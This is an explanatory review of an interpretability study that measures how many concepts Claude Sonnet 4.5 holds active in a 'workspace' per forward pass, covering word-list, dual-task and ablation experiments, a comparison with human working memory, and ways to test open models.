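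These directions explained at most 10% more of the variance in the vectors than the same number of random directions. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, such as which digit begins a page range in a citation. The model depends on this information too. For example, it has to track a line's length to know where to break it. When Sonnet continued a passage with line breaks in the right places, almost no numbers appeared in the readout, but they did appear when it was asked how long the line was. When the researchers swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, Sonnet's answer changed from 46 to 65, but the line breaks stayed where they were.

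Occupancy therefore covers only the part of the vector that the model can put into words and use for a new purpose, so it leaves out some of what a pass holds. It also doesn't count separate ideas, because several word directions may together represent one idea.

A list of active words also does not show binding, or which words belong together. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suspect that the model gives its concepts roles or relations that the lens cannot detect. The figure of 25 therefore does not mean that a model can keep track of which features belong to each of 25 objects.

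### Lists of related and unrelated words

To count ideas rather than directions, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 in the readout of at least one workspace layer. (This cut-off is separate from the occupancy estimate, although the number happens to be the same.)

When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the earlier words were active at any given comma. That number stayed the same as the list grew, because older words dropped out when new ones arrived. Only one or two words were active in any single layer, so a model can hold more words in one pass by having different ones active in different layers.

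By contrast, when the list came from a single category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words appeared in the readout after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The high count therefore reflects the category rather than memory of the individual items. Combining the layers also raises the count, since a single layer's top 25 can contain at most 25 words.

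The category disappeared quickly when the topic changed. When a list of eight animals was followed by eight colours, colour words dominated the readout after a single colour. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed present throughout its block and faded within a few words of the next one. Time alone does not explain this, because early words from a block remained present long after the model had read them, while the category stayed the same.

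This may matter for streams of updates, where old and new values often belong to the same category. If words of the same category do not displace each other, an old value could stay active after a new one arrives. The list experiment did not test this, because none of its words replaced another as an answer.

As the paper describes it, the task also doesn't seem to require the model to remember the lists. A person who reads 80 words with no reason to remember them would not keep many in mind. Six unrelated words is therefore an estimate of how many stay active during reading, and the number might be higher if the model needed the words to answer a later question.

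### Two things in mind while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on something else. When they told it to think about citrus fruits, "orange" topped the readout in the middle of the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2, the readout at the same place contained "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

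They then gave the model two such instructions at once and looked for tokens where one of the two subjects was in the top ten. The table shows how often the other subject was there too. The last column gives the rate expected if the two had no effect on each other, based on prompts with only one instruction.

| Instructions | Both present at the same token | Expected without interference |
|---|---|---|
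| two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals | 46% | 53% |
| a concept and an arithmetic problem | 9% | 29% |

Two concepts appeared at the same token almost as often as expected, but a concept and a calculated answer rarely did. In one case, citrus fruits appeared in the readout at one token of the sentence and the answer "seven" at another. Since each token has its own pass through the layers, the model was mostly doing the two tasks in different passes.

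The model usually managed both tasks somewhere in the sentence. The correct answer reached the top five in 95% of trials when the arithmetic problem was the only instruction and in 72% when there was also a concept to think about. The other rates hardly changed. The paper's main text says that the model has difficulty combining the tasks, while its appendix says that the overall loss in performance is small. The drop of 23 percentage points in arithmetic is substantial. It can't come from adding up errors on the two tasks, because the 72% counts every trial with a correct arithmetic answer, whether or not the model also succeeded on the concept.

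It is less clear what the model was doing when it held two concepts at once. In related tests, mentioning a concept in the prompt brought it into the readout on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. Naming two concepts may therefore be enough to activate both, without the model doing much to maintain them deliberately. A harder test would use concepts the model has to work out from clues.

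The arithmetic result has a weakness too, because the lens may not capture small numbers well. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the directions for number words in 48 trials, and the model's answer never changed as expected unless they strengthened the swap. When "seven" is missing from the readout, the model may still have calculated it in a form the lens does not detect. Asking the model for the answer after the sentence would help show whether the calculation failed or the lens missed it.

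### Removing active words

If the workspace holds intermediate results, removing its contents should matter less when a model writes those results down. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by deleting the ten most active word directions at every token across a range of layers. When they used the widest range, Sonnet's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. It could still classify the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and choose answers to general knowledge questions about as well as before. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, sonnets and several other tasks.

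The researchers also tested Sonnet on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Sonnet lost much more accuracy when it had to answer directly than when it wrote out its steps. They conclude that writing out the steps records information the model would otherwise have to hold in its workspace.

The method may exaggerate this difference. To avoid blocking the answer itself, the researchers did not delete any word that was among the ten most likely next tokens. When a model writes out its steps, each intermediate result eventually becomes the next token, so the method cannot delete it just as the model is about to write it. When the model answers directly, the same result is usually not a likely next token, so the method can delete it. The conclusion is still plausible because written reasoning also helps with counting and visual search, but this experiment alone does not establish how much writing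 reduces the load on the workspace.

### Words missing from the readout

A word that drops out of the readout still has its own record in the input, so attention can retrieve it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the workspace therefore does not have to maintain earlier information. This means the count of six is not comparable to a person's memory span.

The count also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off at the top 25, a word ranked 26th counts as absent even if it still influences the answer. The researchers found the same difference between related and unrelated lists with other cut-offs, so that difference is more reliable than the count of six.

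The lens also has only one direction per token, so it has none for a word made of several tokens, such as "photosynthesis". It may miss such a concept or show only a fragment, such as "black" for "blackmail", so some concepts in a pass are missing from the count. The researchers built a second lens that covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's vectors at the end of passages that stop just before it, then removed from that average what such passages have in common across all words. On two-step questions, the original lens found the intermediate concept less often when its name had more tokens, while the second lens did about equally well at every length. However, the second lens sometimes skipped the intermediate concept and showed the final answer too early.

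### Comparison with the human workspace

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the study, call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), but question how closely the model's limits match human ones. They describe the human workspace as a bottleneck that can attend to only one representation at a time, and say working memory holds three or four items. A capacity of 25 would be much larger. They suspect the method inflates the number, because several output words can describe the same object or scene. In their view, the 25 directions may be better understood as a single state of mind.

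The list experiment supports them, since it found only about six unrelated words across the layers and one or two in each. These numbers look closer to the human figures, but the resemblance may be a coincidence. The human figures come from tests of what people can recall or report, whereas the model did not have to recall anything. The figure of six also depends on adding up layers.

Dehaene and Naccache also predicted that holding two concepts at once would cause interference, as expected if there were a bottleneck. The later experiment found hardly any. Dehaene and Naccache point instead to its finding that performance fell when the model did arithmetic while holding a concept, though only moderately. The effect is often stronger in people, who may notice something hundreds of milliseconds late, or miss it altogether, while attending to something else. The evidence so far therefore favours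 a limit on calculating while something else is active over a general limit of one item at a time.

Their other main doubt concerns ignition, the sudden change by which information either enters the human workspace fully or stays out. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by blending the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and putting the result into sentences about, for example, where someone's sister had always wanted to go. In early layers, the model's vectors reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, they were nearly always close to one country or the other.

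This differs from the mixed prompts of Xiong and colleagues, where Llama's task vectors stayed between the tasks and both answers kept some probability. The two results come from different models and need not conflict. A place name in a sentence normally refers to one country, so training favors settling on one. Examples of two tasks are evidence for both, so a model that predicts the next token well should give both answers some probability. A single pass can apparently settle on one alternative or keep both, depending on what the alternatives are.

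The commentary is not fully independent, because Dehaene and Naccache wrote it after several exchanges with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the study. The study also changed partly in response to their questions, and the additions included the tests of ambiguous names and of combined tasks. Their failed prediction about two concepts is more informative because they made it in their first draft, before the result was available to them. But they ran no experiments of their own on the model.

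### Testing other models

All the capacity measurements come from Anthropic's own models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has since released newer Claude models. The study does not establish how capacity changes with model size or when in training the workspace appears. However, a version of the model that had not yet been trained as an assistant already has a workspace, so the workspace is not just a product of that training.

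Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on Claude because they lack access to its internal vectors, but they can repeat them on open models, for which the website Neuronpedia hosts a version of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues have also published their code and prompts. Building a lens takes little data, since one built from ten texts found hidden concepts better than two older methods did. A useful first test would be to run the word lists on open models of several sizes and then ask the models for words that have dropped out of the readout. If the models can still name them, the count of six is a limit on what is active at one position rather than on what the model remembers.
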